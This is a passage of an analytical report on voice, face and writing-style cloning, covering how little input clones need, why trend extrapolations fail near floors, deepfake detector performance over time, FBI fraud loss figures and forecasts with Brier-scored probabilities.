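A defender who already has many recordings of the person has an advantage over an ordinary detector, which has no information about the speaker. Forensic experts likewise compare a recording from a crime with recordings of a suspect. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* warns that the automatic systems in forensic laboratories are much less accurate when a recording is a clone, and argues that experts should check for cloning before they compare voices. The recordings they receive are often short or noisy, which makes both steps harder.

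A hypothetical example shows how much it can help to have many real recordings of a customer. Suppose a program scores the customer's recordings at an average similarity of 0.70 to one another, and a clone at an average of 0.60 to those recordings. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, with half the variance coming from the suspect clip and half from the real recording it is compared with.

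With one real recording, the mean scores for real and cloned clips are 1.25 standard deviations apart (d′ = 0.10 / 0.08), which corresponds to an equal error rate (EER) of about 27%. Averaging the scores from 50 real recordings removes almost all of the variance they contribute, which is half the total. The standard deviation falls to 0.057, d′ rises to 1.75 and the EER drops to about 19%.

| Real recordings of the customer | d′ | EER |
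|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 27% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 21% |
| 50 | 1.75 | 19% |
| No limit | 1.77 | 19% |

The first few recordings bring most of the gain, because adding more can't reduce the variation in the suspect clip. A longer suspect clip would help reduce it.

The defender can also use the stored recordings to learn habits that similarity scores mostly miss. Hours of real calls would show how fast a customer usually talks, where they pause and how much their pitch varies, and a clone made from a few seconds of speech may get these habits wrong. The method should therefore work best against the clones that need the least audio. It still needs enough suspect speech to show a habit, and a customer who is ill, upset or calling from a car may not sound like their past recordings.

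The size of the advantage depends on who else has the recordings. A bank may hold years of a private customer's calls that nobody else can download, but anyone can collect a politician's speeches and use them to make a closer clone.

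## Extrapolating the voice trend

The table shows how much speech cloning systems need alongside how often detectors fail, the two series of measurements available for predicting where voice cloning is heading. The third column gives the gap between listeners' similarity ratings for clones and for real recordings of the same people, on a five-point scale, so a smaller gap means a closer copy. The last two columns give results for detectors trained largely on fakes from 2019, by the year of the generator they faced. The percentages are equal error rates (EERs) for XLS-R with SLS on the AUDETER fakes. The descriptions come from Berisha and colleagues' yearly chart for a different detector.

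| Year | Enrollment audio | Likeness gap | EER on AUDETER | Berisha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 20 minutes (Deep Voice 2) | 0.50 (Google's 2018 test of a similar design) | no figure | no figure |
| 2018 | 5 s (Google) | 1.39 | no figure | no figure |
| 2019 | no new figure | no figure | no figure | low |
| 2020 | no new figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2021 | no new figure | no figure | 48% (VITS) | low |
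| 2022 | 3 s (YourTTS, as Microsoft tested it) | 1.05 (audiobooks) | 11% (YourTTS) | modest |
| 2023 | 3 s (VALL-E) | 0.48 | 18% and 45% (two other systems) | no figure |
| 2024 | 3 s (VALL-E 2) | 0.05 or less | 13% to 22% (three other systems) | much higher |
| 2025 | no new figure | no figure | 33% to 66% (four systems) | no figure |
| 2026 | 3 s (Qwen3-TTS) | no listener ratings | no figure | no figure |

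Every likeness gap except the one in the 2022 row comes from VCTK voices. YourTTS is the only system in the table with its own length, likeness gap and error rate. Microsoft did not release VALL-E or VALL-E 2, and the AUDETER team tested other systems from those years.

Nearly all of the fall in enrollment audio happened between 2017 and 2018, before the earliest detection figure. Since 2022 the required length has stayed at three seconds, while the AUDETER detector's error has ranged from 11% to 66%. Because the two series never changed over the same period, we can't use them to determine whether a shorter requirement goes with worse detection.

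### The halving calculation

The simplest way to extrapolate the length is to assume that it keeps halving at a steady pace. If it falls from *n*₀ seconds to *n*₁ seconds in *T* months, then

months per halving = *T* / log₂(*n*₀ / *n*₁)

Arık and colleagues reported that Deep Voice 2, from May 2017, needed about 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) of speech per speaker. Google's system needed 5 seconds in June 2018, a 240-fold drop, or 7.9 halvings, in 13 months.

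| Period | Months | Change | Halvings | Time per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 to June 2018 | 13 | 1,200 s to 5 s | 7.9 | 1.6 months |
| June 2018 to January 2023 | 55 | 5 s to 3 s | 0.7 | 6.2 years |
| January 2023 to January 2026 | 36 | 3 s to 3 s | 0 | never |

A forecaster in June 2018 who extended the first line by two years would have predicted that a clone in June 2020 would need

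5 × 2^(−24/1.64) ≈ 0.0002 seconds

or 0.2 milliseconds. In a voice with a pitch of 100 hertz, the vocal cords take 10 milliseconds to vibrate once, so the forecast was for cloning a person from one-fiftieth of a vibration.

The six-year figure isn't much more reliable. In 2018, Baidu's team cloned voices from single clips a few seconds long, and Google tried one-second clips. Wang and colleagues, who built VALL-E, wrote that the 2018 systems could produce high-quality speech from three seconds of audio if the speaker resembled those in the training data. The apparent drop from five seconds to three therefore mostly reflects which length each team chose to report.

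### Why the line breaks near a floor

Suppose that the length can't fall below some floor *F*, and that only the part above the floor keeps halving:

*n*(*t*) = *F* + (*n*₀ − *F*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the time in months since May 2017 and *h* is the time per halving. With *F* = 0, this is the straight-line forecast. With *F* = 3 seconds, the part above the floor drops from 1,197 seconds to 2 in the same 13 months.

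| Assumed floor | Time per halving | May 2017 | June 2018 | Forecast for June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.6 months | 1,200 s | 5 s | 0.0002 s |
| 3 s | 1.4 months | 1,200 s | 5 s | 3.0 s |

Both curves fit the 2017 and 2018 figures exactly, yet their forecasts differ by a factor of about 15,000. On a logarithmic chart, a curve with a floor looks straight until it gets close to the floor, then bends. By June 2018 the length was already close to the floor, but nobody could have seen the bend from two points, so a forecaster had to get the floor from somewhere other than the data.

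Knowing how the systems worked would have helped with the extrapolation. The speaker encoder in Google's system was trained on 1.6-second pieces of speech and processed new recordings in 0.8-second windows, so a clip shorter than 0.8 seconds would not have filled a single window. Even with one second of speech, listeners rated the likeness well below the likeness from three seconds. Developers also have little reason to build a one-second system. It would win few customers, because someone who can record one second of speech can nearly always record three.

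The drop from 20 minutes to 5 seconds also came from a single change of method. Deep Voice 2 could speak only in voices it had trained on, and Google's encoder removed that limit by representing the voice of a speaker it had never heard before. A change like that happens once, so dividing the drop by the 13 months it took doesn't give a rate that will continue.

The clones in the two years also weren't equally good, so it is fairer to fit the line with the likeness held fixed. VALL-E's three-second clones came about as close to real speech as the older design did with 24 minutes per person. From May 2017 to January 2023, that is 8.9 halvings in 68 months, or one every 7.6 months. But this line also fails if we extend it, because by January 2026 it gives 0.11 seconds, which is shorter than most syllables.

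### Better quantities to forecast

A forecaster can avoid the floor by fixing the length of the recording and predicting the likeness of the clone. On VCTK, the gap in likeness between cloned and real speech fell from 1.39 points in June 2018 to 0.48 in January 2023, and a straight line through those figures reaches zero in about June 2025. Chen and colleagues reported a gap of 0.05 or less for VALL-E 2 in June 2024, so the forecast would have been about a year late. That error is fairly small, but some of the improvement came from using a different panel of listeners, who also rated a retrained VALL-E within 0.15 points of real speech.

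Likeness also has a limit, because a clone can't usefully sound more like a person than the person does. Clones of read English made from three seconds of speech have about reached that limit, so the harder measurements are now the ones worth forecasting.

One example is recordings from everyday conditions, where even the best system in Zyphra's November 2026 test fell slightly short of real speech. A forecast should also track how often clones get words wrong, because a clone that garbles a sentence won't fool many people.

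Voice cloning has more room to improve on voices that are rare in the training data, including those of people with unusual accents or who speak less widely recorded languages. The average score across 20 languages can rise while the lowest stays the same, so the lowest score is more useful for judging whose voices remain hard to copy.

For detection, the best quantity to extrapolate is the error of a detector of fixed age, where age is the time between the newest fakes in the detector's training data and the release of the generator it has to catch. Berisha and colleagues followed one detector trained on 2019 fakes, so its age grew from zero to five years over the period they charted. A rise in its error could mean that generators are becoming harder to detect in general, or only that the detector was getting old. If researchers instead tested a one-year-old detector every year, the error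 would rise only if a year of progress in generators increased detectors' error more than it used to. Nobody appears to have published such a series.

### A 2018 forecast, scored

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, OpenAI and several policy organizations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), an assessment of how criminals and governments might abuse AI. It covers technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, a period that ended in February 2023. Several of the researchers' expectations concern voices.

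| Expectation in 2018 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices could become indistinguishable from genuine recordings, absent special authentication | Strangers did little better than guessing on one set of clones in October 2024, but detectors still catch many | Right for strangers' ears, after the window closed |
| Attackers will use synthetic speech to impersonate people | A faked voice cost a company $243,000 in 2019 | Right, within two years |
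| Cheaper attacks will make new targets worthwhile | Callers have used cloned voices on ordinary families | Right in direction, with no size given |
| Limiting the spread of code will not fully prevent misuse | OpenAI held back Voice Engine in 2024, and Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS for download in 2026 | Right |
| Recording and authentication technology "still has an edge over forgery technology" but may lose it | Updated detectors do well on familiar fakes and badly on some unfamiliar ones | Unsettled |

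This is a good record, but the wording made it easy to achieve. Brundage and colleagues wrote that voices "could" become indistinguishable and that forgeries "may" undermine trust in recordings, and they described their scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts. A statement that something could happen is almost impossible to get wrong. They gave no probabilities or thresholds, so no one can calculate how well calibrated they were.

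Brundage and colleagues argued from the economics of fraud and from general properties of AI software, which is cheap to run many times and easy to copy. They did not predict how many seconds of audio cloning would need. A tailored scam takes skilled work, because the criminal has to choose a target, study the people around them and invent a plausible message. Criminals therefore reserved that effort for valuable targets and sent everyone else crude mass mailings, which were profitable because of their volume. Brundage and colleagues expected that if software did the skilled work, tailored scams would reach people who had never been worth the effort.

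### Why losses don't follow the seconds

To see how many more people become exposed as systems need less speech, suppose, using invented numbers, that people's public recordings are distributed like this:

| Speech needed | Share of people with that much speech online |
|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.01% |
| 20 minutes | 2% |
| 30 seconds | 40% |
| 5 seconds | 55% |
| 3 seconds | 56% |

Cutting the speech required from 20 minutes to 5 seconds makes it possible to clone the voices of another 53% of people. Cutting it from 5 seconds to 3 adds only 1%, because almost anyone who has posted three seconds of talking has posted five. The real shares may be quite different, but the pattern is probably similar, since people post clips of at least several seconds.

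Exposure is also only one part of what determines losses. Roughly,

losses = people within reach × attempts per person × share who believe the call × share of those who pay × average payment

The number of seconds of speech needed to clone a voice affects how many people can be cloned. It also affects how closely the clone resembles the speaker, and therefore the share of listeners who believe the call. Once most people's voices can be cloned, losses depend mainly on other factors.

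A case from Florida shows how much of a voice-cloning scam has nothing to do with the clone. SmarterArticles' blog post *The Three-Second Theft* (2026) retells the story of Sharon Brightwell, a retiree in Dover, whose case local news outlets covered in the summer of 2025. She answered the phone and heard crying from someone she took to be her daughter April, though April had been at work all morning. The caller said that she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving, and that the police had taken her phone. A man then took over the call, said he was April's attorney and asked for $15,000 in cash for bail. He told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for. Within the hour she had withdrawn it and handed it to a courier.

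The cloned voice had only a few lines, and crying would have covered many of its flaws, so a better copy would hardly have made the call more effective. The scammers also needed to know how to reach Brightwell and that she had a daughter, and they needed a story, a convincing lawyer, and someone to collect the money. Callers were pretending to be relatives in trouble long before voice cloning, and victims usually have no recording that could be checked afterwards for a synthetic voice.

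*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a similar crime and includes advice from a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion. She argues that a familiar voice lowers people's defenses, and recommends that every family agree on a safe word. Her argument weakens the hope that relatives will notice a poor clone because they know the voice well. Relatives may be better than strangers at hearing a difference, but they also have the strongest reason to act before they think.

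A safe word works equally well whether a clone was made from three seconds of speech or three hours. By contrast, the FBI advised people in a 2026 notice to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice, though it warned that a real contact and a clone "can sound nearly identical". Berisha and colleagues recommend that banks treat a detector's verdict as one signal among several, alongside checks such as confirming a request through another channel. Safe words and confirmation checks reduce the share of people who pay scammers, however good clones become.

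Scams can also be stopped at the payment stage. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and succeeded with $679 million, or 58%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Freezing transfers doesn't help victims who have given cash to a courier.

### What the loss figures count

In April 2026, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published losses from AI-related fraud for the first time, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted. In 2025, people filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losing $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses the center recorded across all complaints. The table combines the FBI's totals for six kinds of crime with the AI-related amounts that PPC Land took from the same year's report.

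| Type of crime | All losses, 2025 | Losses where the victim mentioned AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Tech and customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
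| Employment | $363 million | almost $13 million | 4% |

Scams like the one that targeted Brightwell, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in an emergency, accounted for just over $5 million. That is less than 1% of the AI-related losses and about 330 times what she lost.

None of these figures measures the harm from voice cloning. The center applied the AI label only when a victim mentioned AI, so it missed victims who never suspected AI was involved. iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* that the FBI acknowledged the total could be too low. The total could also include people who mistook an ordinary impostor for AI.

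The categories mix techniques as well. Investment scams use fake videos and voices of celebrities alongside written messages, and criminals who impersonate a company's boss may send AI-written emails, make a call in a cloned voice, or both. Nobody can tell from the totals how much of the $632 million or the $30 million depended on a cloned voice, how much speech the criminals had copied from, or how much they would have stolen without AI. Because the category is new, there is no earlier figure to show whether the losses are growing.

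Many victims also never complain to anyone. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025, more than four times the losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission. The estimate comes from a survey of 5,173 adults in January and February 2026, 6% of whom said someone had scammed them in the previous year.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, scaled up the FBI's figures to reach a much higher total of $148.2 billion. Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, as is the group's estimate for cryptocurrency losses, so the group seems to have used a single multiplier. That multiplier would be right for AI fraud only if its victims fail to report their losses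 as often as other victims do and always recognize when AI was used. Seven times the $5 million for cloned-voice emergencies would be about $35 million, still a small part of either total.

### Four forecasts that can be checked

A forecast needs a deadline, a source that will settle it and a probability. It is usually scored with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The probabilities below are rough judgments from the evidence so far.

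I put the probability at 15% that a developer will claim to clone a voice from one second of speech or less by December 31, 2027. The claim counts if it appears as the minimum in the official documentation of a system that the public can download or buy. Leading systems have stayed at three seconds for almost four years, and a lower number would bring their makers little except publicity. But there are many developers, a one-second claim would attract attention, and Google had a system running on one second of speech in 2018. Such a claim would be very weak evidence about the risk to anyone.

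I give a 68% chance that, by the same date, someone will publish results showing that a downloadable system matches real speech on everyday recordings. To count, the system must score at least 79.3, the score of real speech, on Zyphra's everyday recordings with the same speaker-recognition model. The best system is 1.5 points short. The last stage of ZONOS3-Mini's training alone added 3.3 points, and nearly every system already beats real speech on clean recordings. The forecast combines an 85% chance that some system reaches that score and an 80% chance that someone publishes the result. A listening test would be stronger evidence because developers can train directly on the score, but independent teams rarely repeat the same listening test from year to year.

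I put a 60% chance on detectors from 2026 or earlier missing many of the fakes made by text-to-speech systems released in 2027. The test is the first study published by June 30, 2028 that runs at least three detectors, all public by the end of 2026 and none retrained since, on at least five of those systems. The prediction is correct if even the detector with the lowest average EER exceeds 10%, and void if no such study appears. The detector with 2 billion parameters that Wang, Ge and Yamagishi tested had an EER of only 6.42% on the latest systems in their collection, which is evidence against this. But a detector trained on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 43% on a test built around newer systems that generate audio codes, and even the commercial detector ARCAS had 11% on social media clips. The result will also depend on which systems the researchers choose. In the analysis by Berisha and colleagues,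 the uncertainty around the average error widened for 2024, partly because generators from that year varied so much.

I give about a 30% chance that the FBI will report more than $10 million in 2026 losses from cloned-voice emergencies. Its next annual report should settle this in spring 2027, and I count a missing figure as a no. Losses would have to double from $5 million. All reported losses grew by 26% from 2024 to 2025, and losses among people aged 60 and over grew by 59%. Even the faster rate would bring cloned-voice losses only to about $8 million. Publicity about voice cloning may lead more victims to mention it, though, so the figure could double without any increase in crime. My forecast combines a 35% chance that losses pass $10 million with an 85% chance that the FBI publishes a comparable number.

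## Faces and video from one photograph

The amount of data needed to copy a face fell sharply, as it had for voices about a year earlier. The face-swap programs that spread online from late 2017 had to be trained on every new pair of people, usually with hundreds of pictures or more of each. Systems that generated a whole talking head needed a video several minutes long or a large set of photographs of each person, plus hours of training on a graphics processor, according to *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019). Each head was a separate network with tens of millions of adjustable numbers, much as every synthetic voice had needed its own model before Deep Voice 2.

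Some systems from 2018 accepted a single photo. They shifted and stretched parts of it to follow a moving face, but this couldn't reveal anything the photo didn't show, so flaws appeared when the head turned more than a little. When Zakharov and colleagues tested one of these systems, X2Face, viewers spotted 82% of its fakes made from one photo and 85% of those made from 32. The one-photo minimum was as poor a guide to quality as the three-second minimum is for voice cloning.

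### How one photo became enough

Zakharov and colleagues, who worked at Samsung's AI center in Moscow, took much of their approach from voice cloning. They describe the Baidu and Google papers of 2018 as closely related to their own, with a similar goal and some of the same components. Their system works like this:

1. An existing program marks the landmarks of the face, such as the outlines of the eyes, lips and jaw, in each frame of a large collection of videos.
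2. A network called the embedder takes eight frames from one video and turns each into a list of 512 numbers. The system averages the lists.
3. A second network, the generator, takes the averaged list and the landmarks from a different frame of the same video, and tries to draw that frame.
4. A third network judges whether the drawing looks real and fits the landmarks. Training improves all three networks together over thousands of people.
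5. For a new person, the embedder turns one or more photos into an averaged list, and the generator draws that person in any pose the landmarks describe. The system can also train further on the photos.

In symbols,

frame = *G*(landmarks; *ψ*, *Pe*)

where *e* is the averaged list for the new person, *ψ* stands for the settings that everyone shares, and *P* converts the list into the few settings that differ from person to person. Baidu's voice model had the same structure, with text in place of landmarks. The embedder does the job of the speaker encoder, and the photo only has to show where a new face falls among those the system has learned to draw.

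To test the result, the researchers showed viewers three pictures of one person, taken from different videos, and asked them to find the one fake. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The researchers also computed a similarity score with a face-recognition program, much as others do for voices.

| Photos of the person | Fakes spotted, embedder only | Fakes spotted, with further training | Similarity score, embedder only | Similarity score, with further training |
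|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 46% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 40% | 39% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 38% | 33% | 0.48 | 0.45 |

If viewers recognized a share *p* of the fakes and guessed on the rest, they would be right *p* + (1 − *p*)/3 of the time, so a score of 43% means they recognized only about 15% of the fakes made from one photo. With 32 photos and further training, they did no better than guessing. Further training helped most when there were many photos, as it had with Baidu's voice clips. The face-recognition program scored the versions without further training higher at every number of photos, so here too a program's scores differed from human judgments. The pictures were stills 224 pixels wide, which hide many flaws that a viewer would notice in a video.

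The number of training videos of other people mattered more than the number of photos. An earlier version of the system, trained on about a tenth as many videos, produced fakes that viewers spotted 62% of the time with one photo and 61% with 32. The two versions were tested on different videos, so the gap between them is approximate. The larger collection, VoxCeleb2, consists mostly of celebrity interviews and news reports that other researchers gathered to train speaker-recognition programs.

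### From a drawn head to a talking body

The 2019 system still needed a video of somebody moving to supply the landmarks. *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), built at Microsoft, needs only one photo and a recording of speech, and generates matching lip movements, expressions and head motion. It separates a face into its appearance, its identity, the position of the head and the movement of the features. Another network, trained on videos of about 9,500 people, learned which movements go with which sounds. VASA-1 produces up to 40 frames per second on one consumer graphics card, with a delay of 0.17 seconds, which is fast enough for a live call.

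Xu and colleagues report an average face similarity of 0.80 on 5,400 clips, up from 0.72 before they added a training step that rewards it. We can't compare this with the 0.42 above, because the tests differ and the earlier team didn't train for its score in this way. Xu and colleagues also gave no score for real footage of the same people, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between 0.80 and 1 comes from flaws in the copies.

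ByteDance, TikTok's owner, introduced *OmniHuman-1* a year later. According to Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), it uses audio to animate a single picture at any framing from a close-up to the full body, and handles gestures much better than earlier systems. Their main claims are about realism and flexibility, and they don't highlight a measure of likeness.

General video generators can also produce video of real people. OpenAI's Sora 2, released in September 2025, let users put themselves into generated scenes after recording one short clip of their face and voice. Other generators continue a video from a single frame. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) gave three downloadable generators the first frame of real clips of people speaking. Each five-second continuation took between 3 and 33 minutes to generate on one data-center processor.

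Video generators that also produce sound usually invent the voice. Mikheev and colleagues made one clone real voices by adding a single layer and training it briefly on voice samples. On 30 VCTK speakers, the clones scored 0.766 for similarity on one speaker-recognition model, compared with 0.695 for the best of five rival systems. The clones got 5.8% of the words wrong, against about 1% for dedicated text-to-speech systems. The method clones only the voice, so a full impersonation still needs a picture of the person.

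| System | Year | Pictures or footage of the person | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per person | 2018 | several minutes of video, or a large set of photos | no common measure |
| X2Face | 2018 | 1 photo | viewers spotted 82% of fakes |
| Zakharov and colleagues, smaller training set | 2019 | 1 photo | 62%, same test as X2Face |
| Zakharov and colleagues, larger training set | 2019 | 1 photo | 43%, different test videos |
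| VASA-1 | 2024 | 1 photo | similarity score 0.80 |
| OmniHuman-1 | 2025 | 1 photo | – |
| Sora 2 | 2025 | one short recording | – |

Systems have needed about one photo since 2019, while their output has grown from small still pictures to video of moving bodies with sound. Voice cloning followed the same pattern once it needed only a few seconds of speech.

### What one photograph leaves out

A photo taken from the front doesn't show the profile, or the teeth if the mouth is closed. The system fills these in from other people's faces. This is probably part of why 8 or 32 photos gave a closer copy than one in the 2019 test, since the extra frames would have shown other angles and expressions.

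A photo also contains no movement. VASA-1's movement network was trained on video of many people and has no information about how the person in the photo nods or smiles. Its heads also move less than real ones. On celebrity clips, the average change in head angle from one frame to the next was 0.304, compared with 0.505 in real video. On recordings of lectures and coaching sessions, it was 0.316, compared with 0.405. When Xu and colleagues trained the network on a tenth of the data, the figure for celebrity clips fell to 0.229. More training video therefore makes a copy livelier, but the added movement is learned from other people.

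Lip movements are the exception. On the celebrity clips, VASA-1's videos scored 8.8 and the real ones 7.6 in an automated test of how well lips match speech. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a setting that makes the system follow the audio more strictly, so this is another case where a copy outscored the original because of how the test works.

If an impersonator's face drives the copy, the copy moves like the impersonator. Zakharov and colleagues found that using another person's facial landmarks caused a noticeable mismatch in personality, and their landmarks didn't record where the eyes were looking. Voice conversion has a similar weakness because the performer supplies the timing. But even a three-second clip contains some of the target's pace and intonation, so a single photo leaves out more of a person's manner than a short recording does.

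Most detectors would miss a nod that a relative might recognize as unlike the person's own, because they don't learn how any particular person moves, and the best ones rely mainly on flaws in individual frames.

### Detectors trained on older fakes

In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly clean test at the Alan Turing Institute of whether detectors get worse over time. They used two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake videos of people talking to webcams. The first came out in August 2024, and its makers generated the second in April 2025 with different people and newer tools.

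| Detector trained on | Tested on | AUC | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | First version | 99.7% | 99% |
| First version | Second version | 90.2% | 64% |
| Second version | Second version | 99.8% | 99% |

AUC is given here as a percentage, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. Part of the drop comes from a new kind of fake, videos made from one picture, which only the second version includes. Retraining fixed the problem, but the best results required footage of about 100 people. With only a few dozen, starting from the old detector worked better than starting from a general image model. Almost all of the detector's accuracy came from single frames. In a harder task that also required identifying the kind of fake, adding a network that analyzed the video over time raised accuracy only from 91% to 94%.

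Tests that cover more years show less decline in detector performance, at least until recently. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on fakes from 2019 and tested them on 14 collections of face videos. They conclude that detection has not become steadily harder. Their scores, averaged by year, support this up to 2024, and a newer test by Shykula and colleagues, which includes two of the same detectors, extends the series.

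| Year of the test collections | Number | AUC, Effort | AUC, GenD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| 2020 | 2 | 92.2% | 90.7% |
| 2021 | 3 | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| 2022 | 1 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 2024 | 3 | 87.7% | 92.5% |
| 2025 | 2 | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| 2026 (DF26) | 1 | 44.0% | 54.7% |

GenD is Yermakov and colleagues' detector, and the table uses the version based on DINO, an image model from Meta. Each year's figure comes from different collections, the same weakness as in the yearly chart of voice detectors. The last row also covers a different technique, because the fakes in DF26 are whole scenes from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, while the detectors had trained on altered faces inside real footage. Most of the scenes were generated from text descriptions, so DF26 tests synthetic video in general more than impersonation.

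Systems that animate a single photo match the threat more closely. *FairTalking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 existing detectors on fakes from eight of these systems, and 15 scored below 72%. Detectors that focus on the lips scored 60% and 47%, probably because new generators match lips to speech so well. The best detector, at 81%, was a fairly small network trained on fakes made by blending real images with altered copies of themselves, so it didn't rely on any one generator's traces.

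Detectors that Wu and colleagues trained on the new fakes reached about 99%. That figure probably overstates how well they detect fakes, because the real and fake videos showed different people. A further test with matching people showed that the detectors had relied partly on who was in the video.

A simple detector can do poorly even on a generator it was trained on. In *HumanForge* (2026), an ordinary image classifier was right 99.6% of the time on one generator but only 55% of the time on Google's Veo. More advanced detectors did well on nearly all 16 generators in that test, so the videos did contain detectable traces.

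### The same pattern as voice

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) provides the most direct comparison across video, audio and images. The AUC of freely available detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. These drops are similar, which suggests that the main cause is old training data and tidy test sets rather than anything specific to speech.

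More recent tests of video and voice detectors also gave similar results. On DF26, nine video detectors trained on 2019 fakes had EERs between 36% and 56%, in line with the 54% average for the 2025 voice generators in AUDETER. Retraining sharply reduced the error for both video and voice.

Image detectors may be harder to keep current, though. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) trained detectors on image generators in order of release, tried hundreds of ways of updating them, and tested each on generators released later. Even with the best method, detectors did no better than guessing within three steps. The voice detector that Wang, Ge and Yamagishi updated did better, but it was a very large model.

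Miyachi and Uys report a more hopeful result for their company's product, which caught 92% of fake images and 80% of fake videos that contestants had made more than two months after its training ended. Many of the generators the contestants used may not have been new, though. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the product caught only 24% of fake videos when they set it to flag no more than 1% of real ones. A video platform would need a setting at least that strict, because it handles far more real clips than fakes.

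People are about as bad at spotting fake video as fake voices. In the test by Shykula and colleagues, viewers who watched without sound recognized 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. That gives a d′ of 0.77, between the 0.65 for commercial voices and the 0.92 for all fakes in the 2026 listening game. Viewers leaned toward answering "real" (*c* = 0.32), while listeners leaned slightly toward "fake".

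A fake video call combines a copied face with a cloned voice, and how deceptive it is depends on the combination. *BabelFake* (2026) paired several voice-cloning systems with several ways of altering a face, and no voice system was the most deceptive with every face-altering method. Some combinations that convinced people still contained cues that detectors could use.

### What a forecaster could have seen in 2018

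Google's five-second voice cloning appeared in June 2018, and Samsung's system for animating a head from one photo followed 11 months later, in May 2019. A forecaster who had only the face series in 2018 would have seen some systems that needed minutes of video and others that worked badly from one photo, with no trend between them. The voice series would have been more useful, although its drop from 20 minutes of speech to 5 seconds can't be converted into a number of photographs.

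The method used to clone voices carried over to faces. By the middle of 2018, a forecaster could have known that a model trained on many speakers needed only a short description of a new speaker to copy that person's voice. Face-recognition programs could already describe a face as a list of numbers, and videos of thousands of people were available for training. The forecaster could reasonably have predicted that models would copy a face from one photograph, and that prediction would have come true within a year.

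Extending the trend line past that point would have been useless. Five minutes of video at 25 frames per second is 7,500 pictures, so the input fell by a factor of 7,500 in about a year, to one photo. Another year at that rate would bring it to 1/7,500 of a photo, or about seven pixels of a 224-pixel square. That forecast would be obviously wrong, because the count can't fall below one picture. The amount of speech needed to clone a voice also had a minimum, but it was harder to see.

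Quality was harder to predict from either series. Voice clones came close to real speech in tests of short read passages by 2023 or 2024, while viewers still caught 70% to 75% of the fakes in two 2025 video collections. Face copying started a year behind and seems to have fallen further behind on realism before the generators of 2026, perhaps because a video has to get much more right. Neither series would have helped predict how well detectors perform. The input for a copied face has stayed at one photo since 2019, while GenD's score on new fakes has fallen from 93.5% to 54.7%.

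## Writing style, opinions and private knowledge

A cloned voice or an animated photograph copies how a person sounds or looks, but someone else still decides what it says. Impersonating a person in an email or a long conversation also requires matching their word choice, opinions and knowledge. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can attempt all of this from samples of text. They have been much less successful at it than voice cloning has been with speech, and extra data has often made little difference.

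### Imitating a writer from a few samples

The two main ways to make a language model imitate a writer resemble the two ways of cloning a voice. In prompting, the model receives a few writing samples along with the request, much as zero-shot cloning uses a short recording. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on the person's writing, much as speaker adaptation trains a voice model further on the person's recordings. Researchers often measure likeness with authorship-verification programs, which estimate whether the same person wrote two texts.

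Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well prompted models imitate ordinary people's writing. For each of 100 Amazon customers, they gave six models three of the customer's reviews, about 700 words each, and asked for a review of another kind of product in the same style. All six models were available in January 2026. Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, ran a similar test on 50 bloggers, giving a smaller model, Qwen 3 32B, at least five posts by each. Both studies used LUAR, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and compared the lists much as researchers compare voices. The table shows the similarity scores, which are comparable only within a column.

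| Texts compared | Amazon reviews | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|
| Two by the same person | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Two by different people | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| A person's text and the best imitation | 0.70 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.51 |
| A person's text and the second-best model's imitation | 0.62 (Claude Opus 4.5) | – |
| A person's text and one by a model given no samples | – | 0.48 |

Most imitations resembled the target's writing less than a random stranger's writing did. Sawant attributes this to the model's own style, which is so strong that its imitations of two different bloggers scored 0.86 for similarity to each other. The samples still had some effect, since LUAR could usually match a generated text to the blogger it imitated.

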